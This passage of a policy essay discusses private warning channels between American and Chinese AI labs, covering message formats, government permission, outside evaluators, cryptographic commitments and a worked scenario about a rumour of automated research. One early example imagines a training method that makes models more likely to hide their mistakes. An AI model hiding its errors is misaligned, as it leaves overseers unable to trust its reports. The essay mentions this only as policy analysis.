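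Engineers could also pass on warnings that are too minor or too early for governments. For instance, a lab might notice that a new training method makes models slightly more likely to hide mistakes, and another lab about to use the same method would want to know. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that the governments themselves begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

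Private contacts might keep working when officials stop answering, as the Chinese military did during the balloon incident. They could at least pass on a request to pick up the phone. After the September summit, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before such a crisis happens. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. But better equipment would not help if the Chinese government told its scientists to stop replying.

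Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has written that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it is modest at first. He is right about promises, because a lab cannot make them on an army's behalf, but officials still need help with the parts of a message they don't understand.

### Design choices

Choosing members is the hardest part, because the people who know most about a breakthrough usually aren't allowed to discuss it. At the government talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent a team of technical experts led by two officials, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A private channel could avoid this mismatch by asking each lab to name a senior engineer who understands its newest models and an executive who can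 approve an answer. A small group would keep secrets better, but it would leave out labs that might make the next breakthrough.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose including company representatives in a standing official dialogue instead. The dialogue would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for alerts, and review incidents afterwards. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Company engineers would then have official approval to speak, though they would probably speak less freely. A political dispute could also halt the dialogue, as happened when China stopped the maritime meetings, along with other talks, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

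The labs could write to each other directly or go through a neutral intermediary. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have taken place in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Xiao also wants safe venues for scientists, either online or in third countries. A small office in Singapore, say, could confirm that a message came from the lab named on it, which matters now that anyone can fake a colleague's voice. It could also keep a record in case the labs later disagreed about what they had said. However, the office would add delay and give spies from both countries an obvious target.

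A fixed format would help tired people who speak different languages. A message about a breakthrough would need different entries from Qi Haotian's form for AI anomalies:

- the exact claim, and whether the sender saw the evidence or only heard about it
- how confident the sender is
- what the sender does not know, such as any work for the military
- whether an outsider can check the claim
- the date after which the recipient should stop relying on it

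The last entry matters because a truthful "no" can go out of date within weeks. A form makes it harder to say something unexpected, so the contacts should also be able to talk.

Labs could also agree in advance on what triggers a message, such as a model scoring above a set level on a hacking test. A lab whose model passed that level would then have to write, even if the timing was awkward. But the message would tell rivals that the model had passed it, and a lab that wanted to stay quiet could stop running the test. If labs decide for themselves when to write, they can avoid these problems by saying nothing, which is what a worried rival fears most. A monthly message, even one that reports nothing new, would make silence easier to notice.

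Governments would have to give permission in advance, because a lab facing an emergency can't spend three weeks applying for an export licence. Washington could approve a list of messages that labs may send to named Chinese recipients, and Beijing could do the same for its own labs. Approval would let each government decide what its rival hears, and the recipients would know that the messages had been controlled this way. The approval might not last, as the sudden order restricting Fable showed. Permission to pass on warnings would not make it legal for competitors to agree to slow down.

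Finally, the people on the channel need practice. Lawfare recounts how, before the Washington–Moscow hotline was set up in 1963, the Soviet embassy gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner and could "only pray" that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Operators tested the hotline every hour so that they would find any fault before a crisis. AI labs could hold drills every few months, some at night. But drills would show each side how quickly the other can respond, which is useful to a spy, and someone could mistake a badly labelled drill for a real emergency.

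### Checking a claim without learning the secret

An outside evaluator can check what a model does without telling a rival how the lab built it. For example, a Chinese lab could write 100 difficult research problems and send them to an evaluator working inside an American lab. The evaluator would give them to the lab's newest model and report only whether it had solved more than half. The Chinese lab would learn roughly how good the model was but not see its weights, training data or answers.

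The American lab could cheat by supplying a weaker model. An evaluator with an employee's access, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, could check internal messages and computing records to find out which model the staff were using. The evaluator could also see whether a person had approved each large training run. But an evaluator who works only at that lab cannot rule out a secret project elsewhere, and Beijing might not trust an evaluator chosen by Americans. A team of Americans and Chinese would be easier to believe, as the mixed team at Semipalatinsk was, though an American lab would hesitate to let a Chinese evaluator read its internal messages.

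A claimed pause is harder to check. An inspector could compare a data centre's electricity use with the lab's records of what its chips were doing. If the lab said the chips were serving customers, the inspector could rerun a random sample of the work and see whether the results matched. These checks would make it difficult to hide a big training run in that building, but the lab's researchers could still develop new ideas and test them on a small number of chips.

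A lab can also prove what it knew on a certain date without revealing it until later. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled line of letters that concealed his latest discovery about Saturn. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and wrongly concluded that Galileo had found two moons around Mars. Once Galileo revealed the solution, nobody could claim to have seen the same thing first.

The modern version is called a cryptographic commitment. Suppose a lab writes, "Our model solved 61 of the 100 problems", and adds a long random number. A standard program called a hash function turns this text into a short code, which the lab sends to its rival. Later the lab reveals the sentence and the random number. The rival runs them through the same program and gets the same code, which shows that the lab has not altered the text. Without the random number, the rival could discover the score early by trying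 all 101 possible scores to see which one produced the code.

The code proves when the lab wrote the sentence, but not that the sentence is true. The lab could commit to several different scores and later reveal whichever one it liked. An intermediary could prevent this by accepting only one code per test. If the lab later released the model, rivals could run the test themselves and compare the results. After a few honest rounds, they would have some reason to trust the lab's next report. During a crisis, though, an unopened commitment would do little to reassure rivals, because they can't read the sentence until the lab reveals it.

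### What should rivals discuss first?

Researchers have looked for safe topics by asking what could go wrong and by asking what the two countries already agree on. In their 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues took the first approach, asking whether joint work on each area of AI safety could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

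By that test, verification methods and shared protocols did better than joint testing for dangerous abilities, partly because engineers can develop these methods and protocols without opening up a frontier model. Labs that did test together could limit the risk by sharing their testing methods but not their results.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues took the second approach in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages. Using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, they compared the risks the documents described and the remedies they proposed. They then graded how much the two countries overlapped on each topic, and found strong or moderate overlap on making algorithms transparent, making systems reliable, involving many groups in governance,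 and using AI to improve safety.

These are good subjects for a first meeting, but their high grades may partly reflect how easy they are for governments to endorse in published papers. The former officials whom Kimmel surveyed were more selective because they judged topics by whether talks would be productive. Kimmel suggests starting with information sharing that demands little of either government, on threats where their interests generally align, and moving on to technical cooperation later. He also wants governments to bring in outside safety experts.

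Xiao proposes emergency contact points at the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, and the two countries would notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. She also asks governments not to announce sanctions just before a dialogue. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns, which would help engineers as much as diplomats.

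Dario Amodei and Sam Altman presented bigger plans to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. According to Roytburg, Altman asked for shared incident reports and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Amodei's order makes sense if alerts are useful only when countries can check them. But verification could take years to negotiate, and a simple alert about a runaway model would be useful before then.

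Neither plan, as Roytburg describes it, would require a lab to tell its rivals about a breakthrough that had caused no accident.

### A rumour about automated research

Suppose a lab in Beijing hears a rumour that a lab in California has automated its own research. The Beijing lab would be alarmed, because an AI that improves its successors might put the California lab too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The rumour is partly true. The California lab's models now run most of its experiments, but people choose the research goals and approve every large training run.

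Suppose both labs belong to a well-designed private channel with an intermediary in Singapore, permission from both governments, and an evaluator already working inside the California lab.

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing, which is 5 p.m. on Monday in California, a Chinese engineer hears a rumour from a friend that the Americans "don't need researchers any more". Her manager might decide that asking the Americans about it would make the company look frightened, and order more chips instead.

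By the third hour she has persuaded him to ask. Her form has three questions: whether models choose the lab's research goals, whether a person approves each large training run, and whether the evaluator can confirm the answers. These are much better than asking whether the lab has automated its research, which could mean almost anything, but she forgets to ask who runs the experiments.

Someone in Singapore calls her back to make sure the request is genuine and forwards it in the fourth hour, when it is 9 p.m. in California. If the lab had no one on duty, people in Beijing would hear nothing for the next eleven hours and start to wonder why. But an engineer is on duty, acknowledges the message and promises an answer within a day.

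Executives and lawyers meet in the fifteenth hour, at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The standing permission covers these questions, but an official in Washington could still ask the lab not to answer. Replying "We can't comment" would then suggest that the lab had something to hide. The labs could reduce this problem if each sometimes declined to answer even when it had nothing to hide. They would get fewer answers, but a refusal would reveal less.

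In the twentieth hour, the lab truthfully answers no, yes and yes. An engineer wants to add that models run most of the experiments, but the lawyers object that nobody asked, and the lab cuts the sentence. The evaluator, who has already seen the approval records, confirms the second answer that afternoon. This could have taken weeks if the evaluator had started from nothing.

The engineer in Beijing has the answer by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. She believes the denial because it comes with a way to check it, whereas she would have learned very little from a flat denial. By noon she has briefed officials. One of them summarises the answer as "the rumour is false", which goes further than anything the California lab wrote. An official could just as easily err in the other direction and write "the Americans did not deny it", so she should attach the original message.

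In the thirtieth hour the officials are calmer for now, and they consider using the government line. They could use it to ask what the Pentagon plans to do with the models, which nobody in the private channel knows. But nothing has gone wrong, so this may not count as an incident.

Three weeks later they learn that models run most of the lab's experiments. They will probably decide the Americans tricked them, and they may not believe the next message even if it is complete. The extra sentence would have caused more alarm on Wednesday but protected the channel.

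### Could the channel do harm?

Spies can learn a lot from the questions a lab asks. By asking about automated research, the Beijing lab revealed that it had heard a rumour, and American investigators might use the wording of the question to find the person who leaked it. A short list of permitted questions, which each lab must also answer about itself, would reveal less to spies than a weekend of conversation. But people are often more candid in conversation, so a channel designed entirely around security might be safe but not very informative.

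A lab could send small, accurate warnings for years and then tell one large lie when it mattered most, which is a serious problem for any channel that depends on reputation. Rivals should demand more evidence as the stakes rise, however honest the sender has been. A lab might accept a warning about a jailbreak on trust and test it later, but it should not stop work for six months only because a trusted contact says everyone else has stopped.

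Honest people can also mislead. An executive answering for a lab may not know about a secret government project, and an evaluator's report may be true only of the model they saw. It would help to include these limits and an expiry date on the form, but recipients could still ignore both, particularly if they liked the news.

The objection about helping a rival catch up is strongest when a lab admits to a breakthrough. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that an atomic bomb would work, so they no longer had to wonder whether trying to build one was a waste of time. Similarly, a lab told that a rival had made automated research work would know it was worth spending money on, even without any technical details. The lab that made the admission might lose months of its lead.

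R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that talks could later drift towards enforceable limits on American companies while other countries catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. It still supports discussing shared concerns and crisis channels with China, because neither would constrain American development. A private channel could meet the same condition by carrying warnings and answers but no promises to slow down.

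That would not remove the disadvantage of admitting a breakthrough. An American lab may reasonably keep quiet if its rivals have heard nothing, but silence protects much less of its lead once they have heard a rumour and are about to race as if it were true.
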